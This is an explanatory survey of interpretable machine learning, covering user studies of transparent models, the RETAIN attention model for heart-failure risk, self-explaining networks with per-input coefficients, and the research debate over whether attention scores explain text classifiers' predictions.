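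Interviews with 24 students suggest why. Some multiplied values by weights but ignored the small terms and rounded the rest. Others ignored the sizes of the weights and remembered only which way each feature pushed the result and whether its value looked high or low. People who read a model in these ways may use only two or three features, however many it has. These shortcuts work unless the contributions nearly cancel, and one student found those cases too hard to decide.

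Such a reader would also miss the fault in the apartment model. The weight for bathrooms has the right sign, but its magnitude produces an absurd price for a small apartment with three bathrooms.

How simple people find a model also depends on whether they can see it. With the explanation on screen, people classified 79% of mushrooms as the network did when using the tree, and 66% when using the weights. For wine, accuracy with the tree fell from 75% to 64% when people could no longer see it, while people who had learned the weights were still 72% accurate from memory. This suggests that judges may struggle to use a rule list from memory, although these trees were more complicated than the three rules CORELS found for re-arrest. The participants were also a selected group, because Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded 300 people who failed a short test on reading the displays.

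The number of features isn't the only thing that can make an explanation hard to use. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an earlier study of 100 people in which longer explanations, repeated variables and a larger number of separate ideas all slowed participants down and left them less satisfied.

People must also be able to make sense of each feature's role in the model, even when the feature itself is familiar. The eight-feature apartment model gave the total number of rooms a negative weight to compensate for its overlap with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think some participants may have taken this for an error. The two-feature model may have seemed crude because it ignored the number of bedrooms, which participants could see.

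### Bicycle rentals

Two recent studies used additive models. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to predict how many bicycles a rental service would hire out in a given hour. The model used six everyday features, such as temperature and time of day, and its predictions were off by about 80 bicycles on average. Half the participants saw the model's curves.

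Among the 180 people who had to choose between using the model and relying on their own judgement, 63.9% of those who had seen the curves chose the model, as did 60.2% of those who had not. Average errors were 108.8 and 115.9 bicycles, respectively. Neither difference was significant, and Bohlen and colleagues calculate that detecting such a small effect on accuracy would take almost 1,300 people. People were clearly more likely to choose the model when they could adjust its predictions by up to 50 bicycles (73.9%) than when they had to take its predictions as they were (51.1%).

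This result matches the apartment experiments, where visible weights did not make people follow the model more. It is a weaker test, though, because participants saw the curves only in the instructions, before they knew they would have to choose.

In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result from a preliminary study of 42 people with work experience. They deliberately trained an explainable boosting machine on too little data, which distorted its curves. For example, its curve for wind speed showed more bicycle rentals in strong wind. Participants practised on 16 cases with the curves in view and learned the true number of rentals after each one. On new cases, their average error was 99.3 bicycles, compared with 120.6 for the model. When asked where the model was most wrong, they picked the right range of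 a feature 33% of the time, twice the rate expected from guessing.

People can therefore do better than a faulty transparent model, at least when they know it has faults and the faults contradict common sense. But every participant saw the curves, so we can't tell from the study how much the curves helped. Practice, and knowing that few people cycle in a gale, might have been enough to beat the model. The participants had also heard in advance that the model was unreliable, much like the people who saw the red message about bathrooms.

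None of these studies gave one group a transparent model and another group a post-hoc explanation of a black box for the same task. The mushroom results allow a rough comparison of two sources of error, the explanation's imperfect imitation of the network and people's misreading of the explanation. Someone who read the explanation perfectly would have matched the network only 90% of the time because the imitation was imperfect. Misreading lowered the match by another 11 percentage points with the tree and 24 with the weights. A transparent model removes the imitation error, but people can still misread the model.

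How much an explanation helps also depends on the task. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two older studies of people working with AI advice on texts. In one, where people had to spot deceptive texts, all three types of explanation improved their decisions. But the two tasks differed greatly in how much the explanations added to what people could do without them.

### Experts and auditors

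The participants were crowd workers paid $2.50, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues agree that specialists might behave differently. However, some evidence suggests that expertise doesn't solve the problem. In a field experiment at a large fashion company, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) gave employees recommendations from either an interpretable or an uninterpretable model. According to MIT Sloan, employees accepted the uninterpretable model's advice more often, perhaps because they couldn't inspect its reasoning for faults. Whether rejecting the interpretable model's advice more often is bad depends on how often the rejected advice was right.

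Technical training doesn't guarantee that people will use models or explanations well, either. Kaur and others, cited in the 2021 version of the apartment paper, watched data scientists use additive models and SHAP and found that they overtrusted and misused both.

Doctors use their medical knowledge to judge explanations. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, heart specialists and other health professionals looked at SHAP charts for an AI model's predictions. Many approved because the charts agreed with their clinical experience, and one said of the top-ranked blood marker, "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance." Another said they didn't know what a SHAP value was. Agreement with experience makes an explanation plausible, but it doesn't show that the explanation is faithful to the model.

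A stronger objection is that using a model and auditing it are different jobs. A participant pricing the twelfth apartment wants a number and has little reason to question the weights, while an auditor starts with the weights and looks for apartments the model would misprice. The researchers did this when they set their traps. They saw that the model added $350,000 per bathroom, realised that it would overprice a small apartment with many bathrooms, and invented one. They note that this would have been much harder with a black box. The researchers who examined the pneumonia model's curves were also auditing, with no patient waiting for a decision.

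The apartment results therefore count against showing weights to everyone who uses a model, but not against building models whose weights someone can check. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding the weights until a user asks for them, asking for the user's own estimate first, and training a second model to flag unusual cases. The red message worked because the researchers already knew which apartments were unusual, and a second model would have to detect them without that knowledge.

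## Heart failure prediction: an attention model built so that contributions can be computed

The models in the earlier sections take a fixed list of features, such as a patient's age and temperature. A medical record is a sequence of visits, each with its own diagnoses, drugs and procedures, and the order of the visits can matter. Logistic regression can use such a record only after someone reduces it to totals, such as how often each diagnosis appears. A recurrent neural network can use the order because it reads the visits one at a time and updates a hidden state, a list of numbers that carries information forward. But the hidden state mixes information from all the visits read so far, so it doesn't show what a particular visit contributed.

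In *RETAIN*, Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) built a model that uses recurrent networks only to compute multipliers. The model applies these multipliers to quantities from the individual visits, so a reader can work out exactly how much each diagnosis or drug added to the predicted risk of heart failure.

### How RETAIN computes a risk

RETAIN is short for "reverse time attention". It receives each visit as a list of zeros and ones that marks which of 615 kinds of diagnosis, drug and procedure the visit included. Each kind is called a code, and the average visit has three. The calculation has five steps:

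1. Training gives every code an embedding, a fixed list of 128 numbers. The embeddings of the codes at visit j add up to the visit's own embedding, vⱼ.
2. A recurrent network reads the visits from latest to earliest and computes one number for each. Rescaled in the usual way, these numbers are the attention scores, αⱼ.
3. A second recurrent network reads the visits in the same order and computes a list βⱼ for each, with one number between −1 and 1 for every entry in the embedding.
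4. The model multiplies each entry of vⱼ by the matching entry of βⱼ, multiplies the results by αⱼ, and adds up the lists from all visits.
5. It multiplies the 128 sums by fixed output weights w, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the total from log odds to a probability.

Choi and colleagues call the numbers in βⱼ "variable-level" attention, but they belong to positions in the embedding, not to medical codes. To get from there to the codes, write uₖ for the embedding of code k, and let xⱼₖ be 1 if code k appears at visit j and 0 if not. Then vⱼ is the sum of xⱼₖuₖ over all codes, and the whole model becomes

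log odds = b + Σⱼ Σₖ αⱼ × w·(βⱼ ⊙ uₖ) × xⱼₖ

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry, and w· means multiplying each entry by its output weight and adding the results. Each term in the double sum is the contribution of one code at one visit.

Suppose embeddings had only two entries, with output weights of 1 and 3. One visit has an attention score of 0.4 and a β of (0.5, −0.5). Multiplying a code's embedding of (2, 1) by β, entry by entry, gives (1, −0.5). Applying the output weights gives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and multiplying by the attention score gives −0.2, so the code lowers the log odds by 0.2. A second code at the same visit, with the embedding (1, −1), adds 0.8 by the same arithmetic, so the visit adds 0.6 in total.

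### Why each visit needs its own embedding

Attention models of the time ordinarily applied their scores to the hidden states of a recurrent network. Suppose a patient has heart valve disease at the first visit and a rash at the second. The valve disease gives the first hidden state a value of 1. The rash adds nothing, but the network carries the 1 forward, so the second hidden state is also 1. If the attention scores are 0.1 and 0.9, the second hidden state contributes 0.9 of the total of 1, even though the whole total comes from the valve disease.

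In RETAIN, the second visit's embedding contains only the rash. The valve disease can still affect the multipliers, but the model cannot count the disease's contribution to the total under the wrong visit.

This restriction did not reduce accuracy in the original test. The data came from Sutter Health, an American health system, and covered 14 million visits by 263,683 patients. Choi and colleagues selected 3,884 patients who later received a diagnosis of heart failure and 28,903 similar patients who did not. The models used visits from the 18 months before the diagnosis.

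| Model | Input | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Code counts | 0.7900 |
| Neural network without recurrence | Code counts | 0.8256 |
| Attention over recurrent hidden states | Visits in order | 0.8624 |
| Recurrent network | Visits in order | 0.8706 |
| RETAIN | Visits in order | 0.8705 |

The last three are effectively tied, since each figure has a standard deviation of about 0.008. The neural network that used only counts closed less than half of the gap between logistic regression and RETAIN. Most of the remaining gap presumably came from using the order of the visits.

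Recurrent networks were a strong baseline in 2016, but researchers have since turned to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. In *Early detection of heart failure using in-patient longitudinal electronic health records*, Drozdov, Szubert and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to identify people at risk of a first hospital stay for heart failure within three years. Researchers have also continued to use RETAIN, for example in *Developing deep learning-based strategies to predict the risk of hepatocellular carcinoma*, a study of liver cancer.

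A standard transformer mixes information between visits, so it has no such formula for contributions. In *T-MoXAI*, Inha, Vali and colleagues (2026) used one to predict fertility treatment outcomes, then calculated Shapley values for the visits. Hiding the three visits with the highest values lowered the AUC by 0.042, compared with 0.027 for three random visits. The difference is modest, but patients had only two to eight visits, so the random choice often included the same ones.

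### Attention scores without values

A visit's value is w·(βⱼ ⊙ vⱼ), the amount it would add to the log odds if its attention score were 1. Its contribution is the attention score times the value. Take a patient with two visits:

| Visit | Attention score | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.1 | +0.07 |
| Second | 0.3 | −2 | −0.6 |

The second visit has less than half the attention of the first but changes the result more than eight times as much. It also lowers the risk, which can't be inferred from its attention score of 0.3 because attention scores are always positive.

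Choi and colleagues overlook this when they write that the largest attention scores identify the visits that contribute to a prediction. They use the full formula only to find the important codes within a visit, but the example shows that ranking the visits requires it too. *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes RETAIN as the best-known model of its kind but cautions against treating attention as contribution in medicine. In later experiments on movie reviews and other texts, researchers altered the attention scores to see whether the outputs changed.

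Even a visit's total contribution can hide large effects. *RetainVis* (2018), which presents an extended version of the model, computes a visit's contribution by adding up those of its codes. If valve disease adds 0.8 and a drug subtracts 0.7, the visit adds only 0.1. In an example from *Enhancing the Interpretability of Deep Models in Heathcare Through Attention* (2020), which forecasts blood glucose for people with diabetes, insulin and carbohydrates contributed strongly while past glucose contributed weakly. Each moment's attention score multiplies all three equally, so it could not have shown this difference.

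The lack of a sign in attention scores also matters for tissue images, which models divide into patches. *Finding Regions of Interest in Whole Slide Images Using Multiple Instance Learning* (2024) points out that a patch with a high attention score may be strong evidence for or against a diagnosis. One remedy is an additive model, which multiplies each patch's embedding by its attention score, computes a separate output for each patch and adds up the outputs. These outputs can be negative, so a pathologist can see which patches count against the diagnosis.

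### What happens when the record changes

RETAIN's contributions account exactly for the risk it computes from one record. Choi and colleagues calculate them with the multipliers α and β held fixed, but the recurrent networks would produce different multipliers for a different record, so the contributions can't be used to predict the risk RETAIN would compute from it.

If the constant b is zero, deleting the first visit in the table above lowers the log odds from −0.53 to −2 and the predicted risk from 37% to 12%. Subtracting the visit's contribution of +0.07 would give log odds of −0.6 and a risk of 35%. The actual drop is larger because attention scores must sum to one, so the remaining visit's score rises from 0.3 to 1. Its value stays at −2 because RETAIN reads the latest visit first and computes that visit's β before it reaches the earlier one.

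Choi and colleagues changed a real patient's record in two ways, one of which was to reverse the order of the visits. The patient had skin problems for some time, then an irregular heartbeat, valve disease and coronary artery disease. RETAIN predicted a heart failure risk of 24.7% from the original record, and the skin problems contributed little to that prediction. With the visits reversed, it predicted 9.0%. A model based on counts would have predicted the same risk for both orders.

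They then put the visits back in order and added two heart drugs to the record, and the predicted risk fell to 21.7%. The drugs had negative contributions, but their presence also shrank the contributions of valve disease and irregular heartbeat at the last visit, so the new risk couldn't be calculated from the drugs' contributions alone. Choi and colleagues suggest the result shows that proper medication can lower a patient's risk. But as with asthma in the pneumonia data, the pattern could come from other differences between patients who do and don't get these drugs.

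### Coefficients computed for each input

RETAIN multiplies features by numbers and adds up the results, as a linear model does, but it computes the numbers anew for each patient. Leaving out the constant, the general form is

f(x) = θ₁(x)x₁ + θ₂(x)x₂ + … + θₙ(x)xₙ

A neural network computes each coefficient θ from the whole input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, point out that without further restrictions such a model is no more interpretable than any other deep network.

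Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks*, give an example. Suppose the true formula is x₁ + 3x₂. With x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 4, the output is 14. Coefficients of 1 and 3 give 14, but so do 7 and 0. A network that can choose new coefficients for every input could therefore predict perfectly while always giving x₂ a coefficient of zero. Penalising large coefficients does not solve the problem, because here it would favour 0 and 3.5, which also give 14 and have a smaller sum than 1 and 3.

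A network can also put the prediction into the constant if it computes the constant, as well as the coefficients, for each input. Hammer and colleagues trained such a network on data from the formula 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, plus noise. Its predictions were about as accurate as the noise allowed. But for one test case, where the true slopes were 0.67 and 0.90, its coefficients were −0.005 and 0.009, and nearly the whole prediction was in the constant. Those coefficients wrongly suggested that neither feature mattered.

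The slope of the output as feature i changes has two parts:

slope = θᵢ(x) + Σⱼ xⱼ × (change in θⱼ per unit of xᵢ)

The first part is the coefficient. The second is the feature's effect through changes in the coefficients, which RETAIN's contributions leave out. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola add a training penalty for the difference between the slope and the coefficient, which pushes the second part towards zero. In the example with coefficients of 7 and 0, the slope for x₁ is still 1, so the penalty would be large. When this penalty is small, the model behaves like a linear model near the original input, but not necessarily far from it.

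The restriction need not reduce accuracy much. On handwritten digits, the model was right 99.1% of the time without the penalty and 98.7% with the strongest penalty tested. On the COMPAS data, it reached 82.0%, compared with 78.5% for logistic regression. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola removed COMPAS cases that contradicted a strong majority of otherwise identical ones, so these two figures can't be compared with the roughly 66% in the section on re-arrest.

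They also tested faithfulness by setting one coefficient at a time to zero and checking whether the prediction fell most for the features with the largest coefficients. This is close to a test of arithmetic, because it removes exactly one term from the sum and leaves the feature as an input to the network that computes the other coefficients. Their stability test is more informative. They searched for the small changes to an input that altered the explanation most, and their model's coefficients changed much less than LIME's or SHAP's explanations did.

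### Limiting the network's freedom

Hammer and colleagues use a different penalty, based on how well the coefficients computed for one case predict the model's outputs for artificial cases between that case and its neighbours. In the experiment above, this changed the coefficients to 0.66 and 0.91, close to the true slopes, with almost no loss of accuracy. On seven real datasets, it raised the average AUC from 0.808 to 0.818. But ordinary logistic regression, which uses fixed weights, did as well on average, with an AUC of 0.820.

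Another approach starts from fixed weights and adjusts them. *NIMO* (2025) keeps one coefficient per feature for the whole population and uses a neural network to add corrections for each case. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) applies a similar idea to tabular foundation models, the pretrained networks that now outperform additive models. It fits one linear model to the foundation model's predictions for a whole dataset. For each new case, it uses the foundation model's internal representations to find up to 400 similar past cases, then fits a second linear model to the first one's errors on those cases. The prediction is the sum of the two linear models.

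Across 386 evaluations, this method was on average 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the foundation model, and it beat CatBoost in 266. It also beat explainable boosting machines on all four collections of datasets, by 0.8 to 3.8 points. These results suggest that a model with exact contributions can recover much of the accuracy that additive models lose, but the training sets had at most 1,600 rows, so results may differ for larger ones. The method also gives the reader a new set of coefficients for each case, whereas an additive model gives one set of curves to inspect.

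The contributions also leave out how the features affected which similar cases the method selected, so a feature with a coefficient of zero can still change the prediction. On artificial data, LIME applied to the foundation model was better than the coefficients at identifying the features that had generated the outcome, with an average F1 score of 0.71 against 0.54 (1 is perfect). Eisenberg and colleagues reply that LIME's numbers do not determine any prediction. That is a good reason to prefer the coefficients for explaining the model, but not for identifying what produced the data.

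### A coefficient for every pixel

For images, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola let the network learn its own features, such as the strokes in a handwritten digit, and multiply those by coefficients. In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) altered an image of a 9 so that the network still classified it as a 9, but the learned features looked like those of a 2. The coefficients hardly changed, so making them stable had not made the explanation stable. Concept bottlenecks also predict from intermediate features, but give those features names that people understand.

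Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, object that learned features add a second black box to the one that computes the coefficients. Their pointwise-interpretable networks, or PiNets, use features that a person chooses, such as an image's pixels. An encoder condenses the image, and a decoder expands the result into a map with one coefficient per pixel. The model multiplies each coefficient by its pixel's value and adds up the products.

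One test of PiNets used artificial images of squares, circles and triangles. The task was to say whether an image contained a triangle, so a useful map should highlight the triangles. With a simple decoder, the network classified images accurately, but its maps were hardly better than chance at finding triangles, even though the contributions added up exactly to the output. Apparently the encoder had already computed the answer, and the decoder only had to spread it over the pixels in some way that gave the right total.

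A decoder that preserves the layout of the image produced much better maps. Without adjustment, they beat those from Grad-CAM, a post-hoc method based on gradients. After Lobet and Chiaromonte chose the best cut-off for converting each map to a yes or no per pixel, PiNets matched Grad-CAM only with further help, such as averaging ten networks. Showing the network the correct maps for 25 of its 800 training images made its own maps nearly perfect. Training took about twice as long as for an ordinary network.

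Lobet and Chiaromonte also checked whether the highlighted pixels were enough for the prediction. They multiplied the image by the network's own map and fed the result back into the network. Accuracy often fell, which means the network had relied on something outside the highlighted area. The fall was much smaller when they averaged networks or trained them to produce the same map both times.

A test on satellite images of floods left out the pixel values, so each coefficient was itself a contribution. It gave the fraction of a pixel that the network counted as water, and the sum was the estimated flooded area. The network was trained only on the total flooded area in each image, not on the water's location. Its maps still captured 80% of the water, compared with 90% for a network trained on hand-drawn maps. They were less precise, with an overlap of 0.26 between mapped and actual water,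 compared with 0.33 for the other network (1 would be a perfect match).

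## Movie reviews: attention over single words and over mixed context

Attention scores are a much better guide to which words affect a text classifier's output when each score belongs to a single word than when it belongs to a hidden state that mixes many words. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) ranked the words of each text by attention score and again by how sensitive the output was to each word. On IMDB, a collection of movie reviews labelled positive or negative, the average correlation between the two rankings was 0.37 for a recurrent network and 0.65 for a simple model that processed each word alone. On messages about hockey or baseball from the 20 Newsgroups collection, it was about 0.1 for the recurrent network and 0.65 for the simple model.

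The correlation is Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.37 means that the rankings agree on 68.5% of pairs, and a τ of 0.65 means that they agree on 82.5%. At 0.1 they agree on 55%, only slightly more than the 50% expected by chance.

RETAIN, the heart failure model, applies its attention scores to embeddings that each represent a single visit. Jain and Wallace tested the more common design, which applies the scores to a recurrent network's hidden states.

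### Two ways to encode a review

The recurrent model is a bidirectional LSTM (long short-term memory, a recurrent network designed to carry information across long sequences). It processes the review in both directions, so the hidden state at any word can contain information from the whole text. The simple model computes each hidden state from a single word's embedding. In both models, an attention mechanism scores each hidden state, and the prediction depends on the average of the hidden states weighted by these scores.

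In the simple model, a word has the same hidden state wherever it appears. Its value (what it would add to the log odds with a score of 1) is therefore fixed, and so is its attention score before the scores are rescaled to sum to one. A dictionary with two numbers for each of the 13,916 words in the vocabulary would describe the whole IMDB classifier. Such a dictionary wouldn't work for the recurrent model, because its hidden state for "good" can differ after "not" and after "very".

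Jain and Wallace trained the models to classify single texts, such as reviews, news articles and hospital discharge notes. They also trained them on pairs of texts, such as a question and a news story, or two sentences, one of which might follow from the other. The simple model classified single texts about as well as the recurrent one but was much worse at answering questions.

They measured each word's importance in two ways. One was the gradient (the slope of the output with respect to that word), computed with the attention scores held fixed. The other was leave-one-out, in which they deleted the word, ran the model again and recorded how much the output changed. The ranges below cover the different predicted classes.

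| Task | Recurrent model, gradient | Simple model, gradient | Recurrent model, leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Business or world news | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.32–0.35 |
| Diabetes in discharge notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Questions about CNN stories | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
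| Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |

Part of the simple model's advantage on the gradient is built into the arithmetic. With the scores α held fixed, and leaving out a factor that is the same for every word, the slope for word t is

simple model: αₜ × (change in the value of hidden state t)
recurrent model: Σₛ αₛ × (change in the value of hidden state s)

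In the simple model, a word's attention score is a factor of its gradient, so the two rankings are almost bound to agree to some extent. In the recurrent model, changing one word also alters the hidden states at other positions, so the word's gradient depends on the attention scores at those positions too. Leave-one-out has no such built-in link to attention, but its correlation with attention was still about 0.375 higher on average in the simple model than in the recurrent one.

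### Shuffled scores and alternative scores

Jain and Wallace also changed the attention scores of trained models but kept the hidden states the same. They argued that if the scores explain a prediction, very different scores should lead to a different prediction.

One IMDB review includes the phrase "a waste of time". The recurrent model gave the review a 1% probability of being positive and put a high attention score on "waste", which looks like a sensible explanation. But when Jain and Wallace shuffled the scores among the words 100 times, the probability typically changed by only 0.006. They then used an optimiser to find scores as different as possible from the original ones that changed the output by no more than 0.01. The resulting scores were concentrated on the word "was", and the model still gave the review a 1% probability of being positive.

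They measured the distance between two sets of scores with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and about 0.69 for sets with no overlap. For many texts in most of the datasets, the optimiser got close to the maximum. It often did so even where the original scores were concentrated on one word.

The clearest exception was the diabetes task. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the attention scores changed the output a lot, and the optimiser found only alternatives fairly similar to the original scores. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in such notes are enough to indicate diabetes, so the model needs to attend to them. Notes without such words showed the usual pattern.

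### When hidden states resemble one another

Shuffling attention scores can have little effect when the recurrent network has mixed information between words. Suppose a review has two words, "waste" with an attention score of 0.9 and "was" with 0.1. If the hidden state at "waste" has a value of −3 and the one at "was" has a value of 0, the log odds of a positive review are 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 0 = −2.7, a probability of 6%. Swapping the scores gives log odds of −0.3, or 43%. But the network may have carried negative information from "waste" back to "was", so that both hidden states have a value of −2.7. Any scores that sum to one then give log odds of −2.7.

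Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured how alike the hidden states are with a quantity called conicity:

conicity = average of cos(hᵢ, mean of all h)

Here hᵢ is the hidden state at word i, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, treated as arrows. Conicity is 1 if all the arrows point the same way and close to 0 if they point in many unrelated directions. For LSTMs trained on 14 tasks, conicity ranged from 0.43 to 0.77. On IMDB it was 0.69, compared with 0.08 for arrows pointing in random directions.

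Attention scores can still matter when conicity is high, because the output depends on the hidden states' values and not on their overall direction. The states (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) point almost the same way, but with output weights of 0 and 30 their values are 3 and −3. Conicity also doesn't predict which tasks have the lowest correlations between attention and gradients. It was 0.77 for both the hockey and baseball messages and a set of tweets about drug side effects, yet Jain and Wallace's correlation was about 0.1 for the messages and 0.45 for the tweets. Mohankumar and colleagues call high conicity one potential reason why attention misleads, which seems about right.

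Their repair gives better evidence than the measurement alone. They trained an LSTM with a penalty on conicity to push its hidden states apart. A second version subtracts from each new hidden state its component along the average of the earlier ones. The last column of the table shows a model that processes each word alone.

| Task | Conicity before | Conicity after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accuracy, words alone |
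|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.69 | 0.08 | 89.5% | 88.5% | 88.3% |
| Yelp reviews | 0.53 | 0.06 | 95.6% | 95.4% | 92.9% |
| Amazon reviews | 0.50 | 0.05 | 93.7% | 92.9% | 87.9% |
| Questions that need one fact | 0.56 | 0.07 | 99.1% | 100% | 42.0% |
| Questions about CNN stories | 0.45 | 0.06 | 63.1% | 58.2% | 37.4% |

On IMDB, the repaired model was only 0.2 points more accurate than the one that ignores context, so this dataset can't show that the repair preserves the accuracy gained from context. On the Yelp and Amazon reviews and the one-fact questions, which are better tests, the repaired model kept most or all of that gain. It lost about five points on the CNN questions.

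After the repair, shuffling the attention scores changed the outputs much more. The scores also looked more sensible. Punctuation makes up 11% of the Yelp text, but it received 28.6% of the attention in the ordinary LSTM and 3.1% in the repaired one. Computer science graduates preferred the repaired model's highlighted words for 72% of Yelp reviews, which is evidence that the explanations are plausible but not that they are faithful.

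Even hidden states that differ from one another may not be tied to their own words. If a network moved all its information one word to the right, its hidden states would be as varied as before and shuffling would still matter, but every score would point to the wrong word. Something similar has happened in machine translation, where recurrent encoders have led attention to line up words one place off. For a more direct test, Mohankumar and colleagues trained a second program to find a short selection of words from which the model could still predict accurately. On IMDB, the ordinary LSTM gave 47% of its attention to the selected words, and the repaired one gave 76%, even though its selections were shorter.

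### Removing items from the top of the ranking

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set an easier standard, asking only whether attention scores rank the hidden states correctly, whatever words those states represent. They set the scores of some hidden states to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the predicted class changed.

Their first models computed attention over the words in each sentence and then over the sentences, and they removed whole sentences. They used a version of IMDB with ten possible ratings, so a prediction should be fairly easy to change. Yet in 84.2% of cases, the predicted rating stayed the same whether they removed the sentence with the highest score or another chosen at random. Repetition may explain some of this, since a review can express the same opinion in several sentences. When the two removals had different effects,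 removing the top sentence nearly always had the larger one, so the scores carried some information.

Serrano and Smith then removed items one after another until the prediction changed. If the scores rank the items well, removing the highest-ranked items first should change the prediction after few removals. Attention usually needed fewer removals than a random order. But in every model with an encoder, ranking items by the gradient of the output with respect to their attention scores needed fewer removals than attention at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. This difference is harder to explain by repetition, because both rankings were tested on the same texts. Multiplying each gradient by its attention score often worked slightly better than the gradient alone, as one would expect from the heart failure model, where a contribution is a score times a value.

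They also varied how much context each hidden state contained. Some models used a recurrent encoder, some combined each word with at most two neighbours on either side, and some had no encoder. The less context the models mixed in, the fewer items they had to remove to change the prediction. With no encoder, attention scores ranked items about as well as gradients did, or better. This result fits Jain and Wallace's contrast between the two encoders, and it comes from a test that doesn't depend on Kendall's τ. Dropping the encoder lowered accuracy by three to six percentage points in models with a single layer of attention.

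### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the weak correlations but rejected the conclusion Jain and Wallace drew from the alternative scores. The attention scores come from a part of the network that is trained together with the rest, but Jain and Wallace had removed that part and chosen new scores for each review separately. An average IMDB review has 179 words, so an optimiser has 179 scores to adjust to reproduce a single output. Its success is unsurprising and doesn't show that any trained model would produce those scores.

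According to Bibal and colleagues, Ju and others went further, arguing that a network with altered scores no longer counts as a trained model, so altering them is meaningless. That seems too strong. Changing the scores while keeping the hidden states fixed is a fair way to test whether the last step of the calculation depends on the scores, and for the "waste" review it hardly does. But Wiegreffe and Pinter are right that finding out whether a network could learn such scores requires a different test, and they proposed four.

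The first test replaced the learned attention scores with equal ones and retrained the model. The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of real positives that it finds (1 is perfect).

| Dataset | Learned scores | Equal scores |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anaemia, chronic or acute | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 |
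| Single sentences from movie reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| Business or world news | 0.964 | 0.960 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the last two datasets from their other tests, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". This removes Jain and Wallace's most striking example, the correlation of about 0.1 on hockey and baseball. But a user who sees highlighted words on such a task still can't tell from the highlighting that the model could have done without attention.

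The same doubt may apply to movie reviews. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) later found that an LSTM was 87.2% accurate on IMDB with learned attention scores and 87.4% with equal ones, though the comparison left out reviews of more than 240 words. Bibal and colleagues describe work by Vashishth and others that distinguishes tasks with one text from tasks with two. In translation, for example, changing the scores seriously harms performance, so attention matters more there. But that doesn't guarantee that the scores explain individual words better. In Jain and Wallace's recurrent models, attention scores had a correlation of only 0.20 with gradients for questions about CNN stories.

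The second test trained the same model eight times from different random starting points to see how much attention scores vary without interference. They varied little on single sentences from movie reviews but a great deal for patients without diabetes, so the alternatives that Jain and Wallace found for those patients are less surprising. The variation is still a problem for anyone who treats the scores as evidence about diabetes, because different training runs would highlight different words, as with additive models from the same Rashomon set.

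### Scores that guide a simpler model

The third test took the recurrent model's attention scores for each text and imposed them on a new model that processed each word alone. If the scores were arbitrary, they should be of no use to another model. The fourth test supplied a comparison by training a complete network, the adversary, to give the same outputs as the original but with attention scores as different as possible. Its training minimised

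(difference in outputs) − λ × (difference in attention scores)

where a larger λ puts more pressure on the scores to differ. The table gives the F1 score of the word-by-word model with each set of imposed scores.

| Source of the scores | Diabetes | Anaemia | Single sentences | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the word-by-word model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
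| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The recurrent model's scores were more useful to the simple model than its own learned scores. The adversary's scores were less useful than either set on every dataset except anaemia, where they had stayed closer to the original scores. On the two movie-review datasets, they were even less useful than giving every word an equal score. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that trained attention captures real information about which words matter.

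But on IMDB, the adversary did match the original's F1 score of 0.902 with very different attention scores. One version had an F1 score of 0.906 and a divergence of 0.405 from the original attention scores. With a slightly larger λ, the F1 score was 0.905 and the divergence rose to 0.615, close to the maximum of 0.69. This second version's outputs differed from the original's by 0.022 on average, compared with 0.011 for a network trained only to copy the outputs. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that such networks exist and that this should worry anyone looking for the one faithful explanation. They object that Jain and Wallace's review-by-review search greatly exaggerated how freely the scores can change. On the diabetes task, for example, an adversary with a divergence of 0.646 had an F1 score of only 0.690, compared with 0.775 for the original.

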